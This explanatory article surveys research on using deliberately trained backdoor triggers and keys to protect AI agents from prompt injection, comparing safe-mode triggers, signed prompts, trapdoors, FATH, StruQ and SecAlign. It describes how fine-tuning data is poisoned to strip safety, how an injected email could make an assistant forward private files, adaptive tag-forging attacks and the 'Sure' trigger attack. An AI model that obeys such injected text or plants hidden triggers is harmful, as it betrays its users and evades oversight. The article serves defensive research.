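# Backdoor training as a defence for AI agents against injected instructions

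## What is a backdoor, and how could one protect an AI agent?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a string of characters or a mark on an image. Without the trigger the model behaves as usual, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration with a network that recognised US street signs normally but labelled a stop sign with a special sticker on it as a speed limit.

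Security researchers have mostly studied backdoors that attackers plant, often by poisoning, which means adding examples to a model's training data to create the behaviour. A smaller group proposes that a model's owner should plant one on purpose, as a protection. For AI agents, such a backdoor would have to protect against prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it follow someone else's instructions.

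### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The model only produces output. Ordinary software called a harness builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness gives the model a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message, which may take hundreds of calls. The operator's rules,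 the user's request and whatever the tools have fetched all end up in the same growing prompt.

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email and files. The operator, the company that runs the service, has written a system prompt that describes the job and the tools. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the model requests the messages, and the harness fetches them and adds their text to the prompt. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's private files to an outside address. The model will then either write the summary or request a forwarding call. If it requests the call, a harness without further checks will run it, because forwarding is part of an email assistant's job.

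Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class this as indirect prompt injection in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The attacker never uses the assistant and controls only something it will read, and the person harmed is often its legitimate user. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) write the attack in symbols in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. An agent chooses its action from the system prompt p, the user's request q, the observations O returned by its tools, and the list of available tools T. The attacker adds a text e to one of the observations, so the agent acts on (p, q, O + e, T), with p and q unchanged. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. In the formal definition the attacker also adds tools to T, but the stranger in the inbox example doesn't need to, because the forwarding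 tool is already there.

### Why a model can confuse data with instructions

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that the similarity between the two attacks is misleading, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part of the input is data, so the database engine never executes that part. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

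Developers label the parts of the prompt with tags that mark text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to rank these sources, with system messages above user messages and tool outputs at the bottom. A model that never followed an instruction in lower-ranked text would resist injection, but Wallace and colleagues warned that it would also lose much of its usefulness. For example, a user may well want the assistant to do what a colleague's email asks. In their own training data, Wallace and colleagues nonetheless treated every instruction found in web pages and tool outputs as one to ignore.

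Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, attributed the problem to models inferring the source of a passage from how it sounds, which can override the tag. An email that sounds like the user then gains some of the user's authority. The attacker cannot change the tags, which the provider controls, but can write in any style.

A backdoor might help because its trigger is a signal that the model has learned to weigh heavily and that an attacker cannot write without knowing it. However, the trigger is still just tokens in the same stream as the rest of the input, and the model's response to it is a strong habit that nothing outside the model enforces. David C recommends relying more on fixed limits in the surrounding software, such as denying privileged tools to a model while it processes mail from strangers.

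### The backdoor as a conditional

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a framework for beneficial backdoors in chat models, wrote the idea as a function with two branches. In slightly simplified form, for an input x:

output = U(x) if the trigger is present in x

output = f(x) otherwise

Here f is the model's normal behaviour and U is the behaviour the owner wants the trigger to switch on. In the formula, the trigger is always detected correctly, but a trained model usually has to learn to detect it. The owner fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small chosen set of examples, some with the trigger and the special behaviour and others with neither. The model may learn a looser rule than the owner intended and respond to a fragment of the trigger, or it may miss the trigger in a setting unlike the training examples.

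For this reason Li and colleagues measure the trigger activation rate, the share of inputs on which the trained behaviour appears, separately for inputs with and without the trigger. Ideally the rate is 100% with the trigger and zero without it.

The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues adds the condition that the trigger of a trojan (another word for a backdoor) must be rare in normal use. An attacker needs a rare trigger to stay hidden, while a defender who uses the trigger as a secret signal needs it to be rare so that ordinary emails don't set it off by accident. The same glossary defines a trojan as a malicious modification, so a "protective backdoor" uses the same mechanism but doesn't fully fit the definition, because it isn't malicious.

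### A trigger in the system prompt

The operator can put the trigger in the system prompt to switch on safe behaviour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) devised this method in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* for chat models that customers can fine-tune through a provider's service. A customer can undo the model's safety training by uploading harmful examples. The provider therefore mixes a few examples of its own into the customer's data, each with a secret prompt followed by a harmful question and a safe answer. It later places the same secret prompt before every user's input. Because the trigger is always on, U(x) has to cover normal answers to harmless questions as well as refusals of harmful ones, and users should never see f(x), the damaged model's behaviour.

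In the inbox example, the operator would train the assistant to treat instructions inside emails as content to report whenever the trigger is in its system prompt. The assistant would summarise the messages, perhaps mention that one of them asks for private files, and make no forwarding call. The trigger makes the model more careful in general, but it doesn't identify the bad email. The model must still work out which sentences came from the user and which from the stranger, a task Ye and colleagues think models do badly.

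Whoever trains the model and whoever writes the system prompt must know the trigger, but users and email senders must not. Wang and colleagues used random tokens because users might guess a meaningful phrase and then find ways to break its link with safe answers. Li and colleagues also keep their system-prompt triggers hidden from users, but describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and meaningful, which makes them easier to audit. For an agent that reads strangers' mail, random tokens look like the better choice. A leaked trigger would do less harm than a leaked password, because an outsider who pastes it into an email should, if the training worked, only make the assistant more careful.

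If the safe behaviour appears when it should not, the assistant might refuse legitimate requests, such as working through a to-do list in an email when the user has explicitly asked it to. If the trigger fails to fire, the model processes the stranger's email without protection, and the operator gets no warning.

### A trigger as a key on trusted instructions

The trigger can also be included with the instructions as an instruction key, a secret or reserved marker that marks which instructions come from someone the model should obey. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposed a version for applications built on language models. A separate encoder replaces a sensitive verb in the authorised user's request with a combination of characters that rarely occurs in natural language. The adjusted model turns this signed verb into a working command, but turns the ordinary verb into an invalid command that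 the surrounding program does not carry out. Suo tested the method on single deletion requests, not on agents doing long tasks.

In the inbox example, the user has asked only for a summary, so there is no signed instruction to forward anything. The stranger's sentence is unsigned, and imitating the user's voice doesn't help because the stranger lacks the key. If the user had asked the assistant to send a file to an accountant, the harness would have signed that request. The harness has to sign the user's words before it adds the email text, because an encoder working on the combined prompt could sign the stranger's sentence too.

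The encoder must hold the key and the model must have learned it, but the user doesn't need to see it. The key must be kept secret from anyone else whose words reach the model. Suo says the protection holds only if the signature doesn't leak, and suggests that each user could have a separate set of signatures. Secrecy matters far more here than with a safe-mode trigger, because anyone who has this key can give the model orders.

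The consequences of errors are also reversed. If the key fires when it shouldn't, for example because the model accepts a near copy of the marker or no marker at all, the assistant leaks the private files. If the key fails to fire, the assistant ignores a legitimate request, which is a nuisance, but the user will notice and can ask again.

### A trigger as a trap

A trapdoor is a weakness planted on purpose so that an attacker who uses it can be recognised. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) built trapdoors for image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. Attackers often fool a classifier by making repeated small changes to an image, each chosen to bring the classifier closer to a particular wrong answer. The owner trains in an artificial shortcut to that answer, so U(x) is deliberately wrong here. The shortcut is easier to find than the model's natural weaknesses, and the attacker's search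 drifts towards it. The resulting images produce activity inside the network that resembles the trapdoor's own, and a detector checks each incoming image for that resemblance.

This placement suits the inbox example less well. Suppose the stranger used a program to rewrite the email thousands of times, testing each version on a copy of the model until the copy forwarded the files. If trapdoors work for text as they are supposed to for images, the program would end up with wording that exploits the planted weakness. The detector would flag the email on arrival, and the harness would stop the task before anything left the account. But if the stranger just typed a plausible request, the email might not exploit that weakness, in which case the detector would miss it.

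Harness software can set a related trap without any training. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes listing decoy tools, which no honest task needs, beside the model's real ones. Any call to a decoy counts as proof of an injection. This works only if the model never picks a decoy by mistake, and decoys don't catch an injected email that asks the model to use the real forwarding tool.

The owner must know the trapdoor to build the detector, but the attacker must not know the trapdoor's exact form or have access to the detector. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker can inspect the model's internal parameters, and they also consider an attacker who knows that trapdoors are in use. If the detector leaks, they plan to replace both it and the trapdoor. A false alarm interrupts a legitimate summary, while a missed attack goes through because the trapdoor does not make the model refuse. If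 the detector stops working, the owner has left an easily found weakness in the model.

### Measuring whether a defence works

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a study's scoring rule. The rate depends heavily on that rule. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for tool-using agents, pairs each user task with an attacker's goal and counts the pairs in which the agent carries out the malicious action. *AgentArmor* (2025) shows how strict such a check can be with an email example, in which an attack meant to forward all unread messages counts only if the attacker receives an exact copy of every one. An assistant that leaked all but one would be counted as safe. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore gives both a strict count of completed goals and a relaxed count that includes failed attempts at the harmful action.

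In studies of chat models, "attack success rate" can mean something different. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the answer to a harmful question contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Attack success rates from chat studies and agent studies are therefore not directly comparable.

An agent can also score well by doing nothing, so *AgentDojo* reports utility under attack, which is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts the cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If an attack worked 5% of the time and the attempts were independent, twenty attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and a stranger can easily send twenty emails.

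These numbers mean little unless we know what the attacker knew about the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *AgentDojo* approximates this with little effort by running several attacks on each case and counting the case as lost if any of them works, but that only picks the best attack from an existing list. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, since new defences often look powerful until someone tries. In the inbox example, an attacker who knew about the safe mode would word the email so that forwarding the files seemed to be part of making the summary. One who knew about the key would try to learn or imitate it, and one who suspected a trap would look for wording that avoids it.

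## How is a protective trigger trained into a model, and does it work?

The clearest evidence that a planted trigger can protect a model comes from Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, the safe mode that Wang and colleagues built for fine-tuning services in 2024. The models they tested are several generations old, so the numbers are not a guide to current systems. The work also covers only chat models that answer one question at a time, without tools or text from third parties. But it includes a comparison that removes the trigger and keeps everything else the same.

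### Planting the safe mode

A customer can remove a model's safety training by uploading a few harmful examples to a fine-tuning service. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten examples did this to an OpenAI model for less than $0.20.

A provider can repair the model by mixing safety examples (harmful questions answered with refusals) into the customer's file, but this takes many examples. Planting a backdoor can take relatively few, because the trigger gives the model an easy pattern to learn. Poisoning about 1% of a large training set can be enough. Wang and colleagues therefore had the provider plant a backdoor by poisoning the customer's data.

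Each of the provider's safety examples uses the same system prompt as the customer's examples, but with the secret prompt in front. The provider later puts the same secret prompt before the system prompt on every request, harmless or not.

As before, let p be the system prompt and q the user's request. Let a be the answer in a training example and t the secret prompt. Training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

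− Σ log P(a | p, q; θ) − Σ log P(a | t + p, q; θ)

where the first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the provider's. P is the probability the model gives to the answer, and its negative logarithm shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Minimising the total therefore makes the model more likely to produce the answers it was shown.

Without the trigger t, the two sums conflict. Both contain harmful questions under the same system prompt, but the customer's examples answer them and the provider's refuse, and the customer has more examples. Adding t lets the model satisfy both sums by refusing when t is present and complying when it is absent. Wang and colleagues even expect the customer's harmful examples to strengthen the backdoor, since they train the model to comply when t is absent.

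### What the original test found

The customer's file contained 100 harmful examples. The provider added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in a set of test questions, and used 150 random tokens as the secret trigger. Wang and colleagues then asked the model 275 other questions from the same set and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Model served | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
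|---|---|---|
| Original, before the attack | 3.27% | 5.45% |
| Attacked, no defence | 94.91% | 75.64% |
| Attacked, 11 safety examples, no trigger | 34.91% | 60.00% |
| Attacked, the same 11 examples with the trigger | 3.64% | 14.91% |

The last two rows use the same safety questions and answers, so the difference between them comes from the trigger. On Llama-2 the trigger cut the number of questions answered from 96 to 10. On GPT-3.5-Turbo the safety examples did little by themselves, and most of the protection came from the trigger.

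The protection needs the trigger both in the training examples and in front of each request. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2. When they put the trigger in front of requests to the model trained on the safety examples without it, the attack success rate was 33.09%, almost the same as with no trigger, so 150 junk tokens alone did not make that model much more likely to refuse. When they removed the trigger from requests to the model trained with it, the rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%.

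The 26.18% figure is below the 34.91% for the model that never saw the trigger, so some of the safe behaviour seems to have spread to untriggered requests. But it is still far too high for a deployed model, which would answer about a quarter of these harmful questions if a bug dropped the prefix.

The choice of safety examples made a large difference. Eleven questions picked at random from the benchmark's spare set gave 7.64%, and eleven written by a language model gave 20.73%. The best result, 3.64%, therefore relied on examples that closely resembled the test, and a provider who has to guess what people will ask might do noticeably worse.

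Longer secrets worked better, up to about 150 tokens. Two readable safety prompts used as the trigger gave 7.64% and 7.27%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns random tokens as a trigger more easily because they look so unlike ordinary text.

In a more realistic test, the customer's file mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a genuine task. When the task was summarising dialogues, the attack success rate was 72.00% with no defence, 22.55% with plain safety examples and 10.55% with the trigger. When it was writing database queries, the rates were 55.64%, 14.55% and 6.91%. The trigger still helped, but by less than when the file held only harmful examples. The defence lowered the summary score slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46.

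The secret trigger restored GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusals but not the accuracy it had lost on a science exam. Its accuracy fell from 82.49% to 69.77% after the harmful fine-tuning, and was 69.17% with the trigger.

### Later tests of the same method

Two later papers compared the method with their own proposals. *Safe LoRA* (2024) proposes editing the weights after fine-tuning to keep them close to a direction associated with safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) studies how the similarity between a model's safety data and the customer's data affects how much fine-tuning damages safety. Both also tested SafeInstr, a separate collection of safety examples with no trigger.

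| Test | Customer's data | No defence | SafeInstr, no trigger | Trigger method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe LoRA*, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 1.21% | 7.58% |
| *Safe LoRA*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.85% | 3.64% | 10.91% |
| *Safe LoRA*, Llama-2-7B-Chat | about 50,000 general instructions | 86.67% | 80% | 83.33% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Llama-2-7B | 100 harmful examples | 64.00% | 44.33% | 27.33% |
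| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Llama-2-7B | 100 harmless list-style questions | 69.67% | 60.67% | 53.67% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Llama-2-7B | about 52,000 general instructions | 32.33% | 21.67% | 3.67% |

The percentages are comparable only within the same paper. *Safe LoRA* counts answers without refusal phrases, as Wang and colleagues did, while *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* counts answers that a moderation model classed as unsafe. The 2025 test also started from a version of Meta's base model that its researchers had aligned themselves, rather than from Meta's chat model.

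In both papers, the method greatly reduced the harm from fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and it did so on Llama-3 as well as Llama-2. But the 2025 result of 27.33% is far from a full repair, because the same model had scored 3.33% before the fine-tuning. The method was even less effective against the 100 list-style questions. These contain nothing harmful, so a provider who screened uploads for harmful content would let them through, but they are so alike that training on them weakens the model's refusals.

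In *Safe LoRA*, about ten untriggered SafeInstr examples did better than about ten triggered ones. This suggests that choosing good safety examples can help as much as adding a trigger. It doesn't overturn the original comparison, because SafeInstr uses different questions and answers, so the trigger isn't the only difference. In the 2025 paper, the triggered examples did better, but the questions and answers differed there too.

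The method failed almost completely in one test on general instructions and succeeded almost completely in the other, probably because the tests used different numbers of triggered examples. *Safe LoRA* seems to have used about ten in a data set of 50,000, and attributes the failure to having too few. The 2025 test used 1% of the data set, or about 500. Nobody has shown where between ten and 500 the method starts to work. This matters because ordinary customers are more likely to upload thousands of harmless examples than 100 harmful ones.

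### Backdoor4Good: one recipe for several behaviours

Li and colleagues treat the safe mode as one case of a general framework, Backdoor4Good, which describes each protective backdoor as a triplet (T, A, U). T is the trigger, A is the activation mechanism that detects T, and U is the special behaviour from the two-branch formula. Under this definition, A could be ordinary software that searches for an exact string, but in the experiments the model had to learn to detect T.

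The training loss has two parts:

average loss on clean examples + λ × average loss on triggered examples

The owner turns a clean example into a triggered one by adding T to the system prompt and replacing the answer with U. The weight λ sets how much the triggered behaviour counts relative to the model's ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues' objective has the same form, but the untriggered half of their data comes from a customer who may be hostile, whereas here the owner writes both halves.

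Li and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 200 clean and 200 triggered examples per behaviour. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The four behaviours were all chat tasks: refusing harmful requests, writing in a set style, stating the model's identity, and access control, in which the trigger unlocks medical answers that the model otherwise declines to give.

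The trigger activation rate was 100% with the trigger present in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour, and never above 4% without it. The weakest result was for access control on Gemma-2-9B, where the trigger worked on 82% of inputs. Li and colleagues describe access control as highly reliable when trained alone, but an 18% error rate is hard to call reliable for a permission system, even if it might be tolerable for a writing style. The errors are at least on the safe side, since the model withholds an answer from someone entitled to it.

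For the refusal behaviour, a near-zero rate without the trigger is probably not a good result. The clean half of the refusal data appears to pair harmful requests with answers that comply, and in the sample output the untriggered model goes along with a harmful request. If the test inputs were similar, a rate of 0% means that the model refused nothing unless the trigger was present. The metric rewards a large difference between behaviour with and without the trigger, and one way to get that is to make the model unsafe by default. An operator would do better to measure the untriggered model's safety separately and aim for a high score.

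Li and colleagues report that training changed general ability only marginally, but the evidence for this is also weaker than it looks. One of their five tests is a choice between two options, and every trained model scored exactly 0.50 on it, the score expected from guessing, so that test can't show whether training damaged the models. On a sentiment test, Qwen2.5-7B scored from 0.72 to 0.86 depending on which behaviour it had learned.

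Li and colleagues trained a trigger into Llama-3.1-8B in about two and a half minutes per behaviour. For that model and Qwen2.5-7B, 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation, and triggers of only a few tokens usually worked about as well as triggers of 30. Wang and colleagues needed 150 tokens, probably in large part because their setting was different. Their 11 examples had to counteract 100 hostile ones, while Li and colleagues combined their triggered examples with an equal number of clean ones that the owner had chosen to fit.

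#### Further training

An owner who installs a trigger will want it to survive the model's next update. Li and colleagues tested whether triggers survive further training by fine-tuning the finished models again, either on general instructions, which resemble the original training data, or on code, which doesn't. The triggers often survived training on instructions, but training on code weakened some of them. When a trigger weakened, the model mostly stopped responding to it and did not start misbehaving in new ways.

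This is less reassuring for a safe mode, because if the trigger stops working, the model falls back to its default branch, which in the refusal task seems to be the unsafe one. Li and colleagues also found that, on some models, the safety behaviour was more sensitive to later training than the other behaviours were. They add that the behaviours persist best when the later training data leaves the system prompt unchanged, and less well when it introduces strong system instructions. This could be a problem for agents, whose training data often has long system prompts with tool descriptions and rules, though Li and colleagues did not test it.

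#### Several triggers in one model

Li and colleagues also trained all four behaviours into a single model. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept almost perfect activation for each behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, access control dropped well below its already low score, while the safety, identity and style triggers still worked. Li and colleagues think the behaviours compete for the same internal resources and that stronger ones suppress weaker ones.

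An operator who wanted an assistant with both a safe mode and a trigger for privileged actions would therefore have to test the two together. Good results for each alone don't show that they will work in combination, and the training objective doesn't specify which should take priority. Li and colleagues leave explicit priority rules to future work.

### What does a trigger add if it is always present?

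In the safe mode, the provider attaches the secret to every request. The secret therefore can't distinguish one request from another, which raises the question of why the provider needs it at all.

During training, the trigger separates the provider's examples from the customer's, so the model can learn both behaviours without averaging them. At deployment, the provider chooses which behaviour applies. This method makes sense when somebody else controls part of the training data. Because it depends on the trigger, the provider has to control the prefix during both training and use, a limit that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can leave the prefix off.

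Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, a method from Lyu and colleagues described in the survey, creates the same separation without a trained trigger. The provider leaves the usual safety prompt out during fine-tuning and restores it when the model is in use, so what the model learns from the customer's data is tied to a context without that prompt. Wang and colleagues' control experiment suggests that the prompt has to be familiar to the model, since a random prefix it had never trained on gave almost no protection.

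*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reverses the design by marking the bad training examples instead of the good ones. The mark is a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. When that prompt is removed at test time, the model mostly doesn't show the trait. This avoids having to include a secret trigger in each request, but a fine-tuning service would have difficulty knowing which of a customer's examples to mark.

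All of these designs may leave the bad behaviour in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this directly, though not with protective backdoors, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. The models gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect.

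Dubiński and colleagues also found that the model could learn a much broader trigger than the one used in training. After inoculation, harmless system prompts similar in form to the original brought out the bad behaviour, and so did prompts with the opposite meaning. A provider who tests a protected model only with the intended trigger would miss these failures.

An operator that trains its own agent and lets nobody else fine-tune it has no hostile data to keep apart, so the main argument for a trigger doesn't apply. The operator could train the safe behaviour into the model unconditionally, and then a missing prefix would do no harm. A trigger would still have an advantage over unconditional training if the same model had to behave differently in different products. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' mail should ignore instructions in it, while one that works through a team's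 shared to-do list has to follow them. But the operator would have to vary the trigger to get this advantage, and in the safe mode the trigger never changes.

### Open control tokens for agents

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) make a suggestion that also relies on the idea of switching modes, though most of the paper is about an attack on chat models. They added a trigger word to harmful requests in a fine-tuning set and gave "Sure" as the whole answer, with no harmful text anywhere in the data. After about 50 such examples, Llama models almost always replied "Sure" when the trigger appeared. In 60–80% of cases, the models then gave the harmful answer, without having been trained to do so.

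Tan and colleagues suggest using the same mechanism openly. A developer would reserve a few special tokens, for example one for read-only work and one for tool use, and train the agent to enter a fixed mode when it sees one. In tool mode, the agent would emit only structured tool calls. The developer would document and log the tokens so that an auditor could check what each one does. Tan and colleagues did not build or test this scheme.

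Their results give some reason for optimism about installing such tokens. The threshold of about 50 examples barely changed as the data set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, or between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Protective triggers may follow the same rule, which would fit the later tests of the safe mode, where about ten examples in a large data set were too few and about 500 were enough. But an attack that teaches a one-word reply is very different from a mode that governs an agent's tool calls.

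In the same paper, the Llama models learned something broader than the examples taught, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained on the same data, learned to output "Sure" and stop. A developer who trained a read-only token could likewise get side effects that were not apparent from the training examples, and those side effects might change with the next base model.

Tan and colleagues propose backing the tokens with grammar-constrained decoding, in which software blocks any output that breaks a fixed format. The model can't override this limit, but a format check doesn't test whether a call should be made. In the inbox example, a request to forward private files to a stranger can be valid structured output. In read-only mode, the software could also exclude the forwarding tool from the format. That would stop the attack, but the protection would come from the software and would work just as well if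 the model had never learned the token.

Anyone can type a public token into an email, so the harness would have to remove reserved tokens from outside text before the model reads it. Reserved tokens can also mark which text to trust, rather than switch the model between modes.

### No test with injected instructions

No model in these studies read an email, a web page or a tool result containing someone else's instruction, so none of the studies tested a protective trigger against prompt injection. Wang and colleagues' study and the two later papers tested chat models on harmful questions. Li and colleagues tested refusals, style, identity and medical access in chat, and list agents as future work. Tan and colleagues tested an attack, and proposed the control tokens without testing them.

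The 3.64% may not carry over to injected instructions. Harmful questions in these benchmarks are usually harmful on their face, and a model can learn to recognise their subjects. The stranger's instruction in the inbox example, to forward some files, is an ordinary one that is harmful because the wrong person wrote it. A trigger that makes the model refuse dangerous topics might have no effect on such an instruction.

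The email assistant should also respond differently from a chat model under attack, finishing the summary and ignoring the stranger's instructions rather than refusing. Wang and colleagues' scoring rule would count this correct behaviour as a successful attack, because a normal summary contains no refusal phrase.

The training objective itself could accommodate injected instructions. The provider's examples would need to contain tool results O with an injected text e, and the second sum would become

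− Σ log P(a | t + p, q, O + e; θ)

where a is now the next correct step in the user's task. The provider would also need examples in which the user really does want the assistant to act on an email, or the model could learn to ignore everything it reads. Whether a few dozen examples would be enough is an open question. Eleven were enough to tie a secret to refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat had already learned from its original safety training. Telling the user's instructions from a stranger's is something that models do badly to begin with, so the trigger would have much less to bring back.

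## Can a secret key show a model which instructions to obey?

Models are bad at working out who wrote a sentence, but the harness usually has this information because it fetched the text. It could mark the user's instructions, the untrusted text or both, and the model could learn to act on the marks. Researchers have tried this with secret keys known only to the owner and with public markers. The evidence for secret keys is limited. The best-tested systems use public markers and rely on ordinary software to stop attackers from writing them.

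### Signing a sensitive command

Suo built Signed-Prompt for one command, deletion. Suo used GPT-4 as the encoder, which signs the user's request, and told it to replace any expression of deleting with the secret word. A simple search-and-replace would have missed requests in other languages, and hints such as a user saying they never want to see a file again. GPT-4 correctly handled every direct request, every rewording and 96.67% of the hints.

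Suo made two versions of the model that receives the signed text, one by giving GPT-4 written instructions about the secret word and the other by fine-tuning ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, on examples. Only the fine-tuned version resembles a backdoor, since GPT-4 read the rule in its prompt. Neither version turned an unsigned deletion request into a working command. GPT-4 obeyed all the signed requests, while ChatGLM-6B missed about 13% of the direct ones and 27% of those in other languages.

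The perfect record against unsigned requests is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages suggest groups of about 30 sentences, and no successful attacks in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The attacks were also ordinary deletion requests that made no attempt to imitate the signature or persuade the model that an unsigned command should count. In *StruQ*, a paper on a different defence, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) objected that Suo had not built or tested a full defence that accepts arbitrary prompts.

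A real email assistant would need signatures for sending, sharing, paying and every other risky action. Even then, the signature would cover only the type of action, not details such as the recipient. Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward a file to the accountant, and a stranger's email gives a false address for the accountant. The model could then carry out a properly signed command that sends the file to the attacker.

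### Fresh tags and a check on the output

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a new key for every request and does not train the model. For each request, the harness generates five tags with a hash-based message authentication code, a standard way of deriving unpredictable strings from a secret. One tag surrounds the user's instruction and another surrounds the outside text. The other three label the reasoning, the authorised answer and the unauthorised answer in the model's output.

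The prompt tells the model to answer every instruction it finds, including injected ones, and to put each answer under the right tag. The model doesn't have to resist injected instructions as long as it puts its answers under the right tags, because an ordinary program then extracts the authorised answer and discards the rest. In the inbox example, the summary would go in the authorised section and any response to the stranger's request would go in the unauthorised section.

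Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with 100 examples for each of three kinds of injected task. Five standard attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and at most 10% on Llama 3. They then tried an adaptive attack, which made up its own tags and told the model to put the injected answer in the authorised section. This attack never succeeded on GPT-3.5 but succeeded 26–34% of the time on Llama 3.

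The attacker in that test never learned the real tags and didn't need to, because the tags are in the model's own prompt and the model generates the text between them. The program lets through only the authorised section, but it can't guarantee that the model put the right answer there. When Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method on GPT-3.5, the secret tags also mattered less than the instruction to sort the answers. The adaptive attack succeeded 6–18% of the time without the secret tags and 34–56% without the sorting instruction.

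Wang and colleagues also ran the method on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a model reads a tool result containing an instruction to call a harmful tool. The attack success rate was 0% for both models on 510 cases, even with the adaptive attack, compared with 99.3% for Llama 3 without a defence. This is the closest that a secret key comes to an agent test, but it isn't very close, because they supplied the tool results as text instead of running tools and wrote a separate prompt by hand for the benchmark. On the general test without attacks, a language-model judge's average rating of Llama 3's answers fell from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10, which is a large loss for an assistant that people use all day.

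### Training a model to ignore commands in data

StruQ uses reserved tokens instead of a secret key to separate the instruction from the data. Its front end, a program between the application and the model, receives the two separately and puts reserved tokens around each. Only the front end should be able to produce these tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary, so it deletes any text in the data that would turn into one and repeats the deletion until no such text is left.

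The model then has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues started with base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned them on a standard set of instructions and answers. They left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to the data part, if there was one. Sometimes they put a fake answer and fake delimiters before the added instruction, so that the first task seemed to be over. The correct response was always the answer to the original instruction.

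Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, illustrated this kind of training with a simple example:

- Instruction: write a Python function for the task provided.
- Data: a request to determine whether a number is prime, followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist.
- Desired answer, y_w: the Python function.
- Undesired answer, y_l: a statement that dinosaurs are extinct.

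If x is the whole input with its markers, StruQ minimises

− log p(y_w | x)

which makes the Python function more likely. SecAlign adds the undesired answer. A language model can produce an enormous number of different answers, so making one of them likelier does little to make the dinosaur answer in particular less likely. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, a method for training a model to prefer one answer over another, and minimises

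− log σ( β [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − β [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)] )

π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The first bracket measures how much more likely the desired answer has become, and the second does the same for the undesired answer. β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the difference between the two brackets, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

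At the start both brackets are zero, so the loss is − log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the Python function as likely as before but lowers the log-probability of the dinosaur answer by 20. The number inside σ is then 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. In experiments on Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log-probability of undesired answers to about −140 and SecAlign reduced it to about −300, without making the desired answers less likely.

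#### Security and utility

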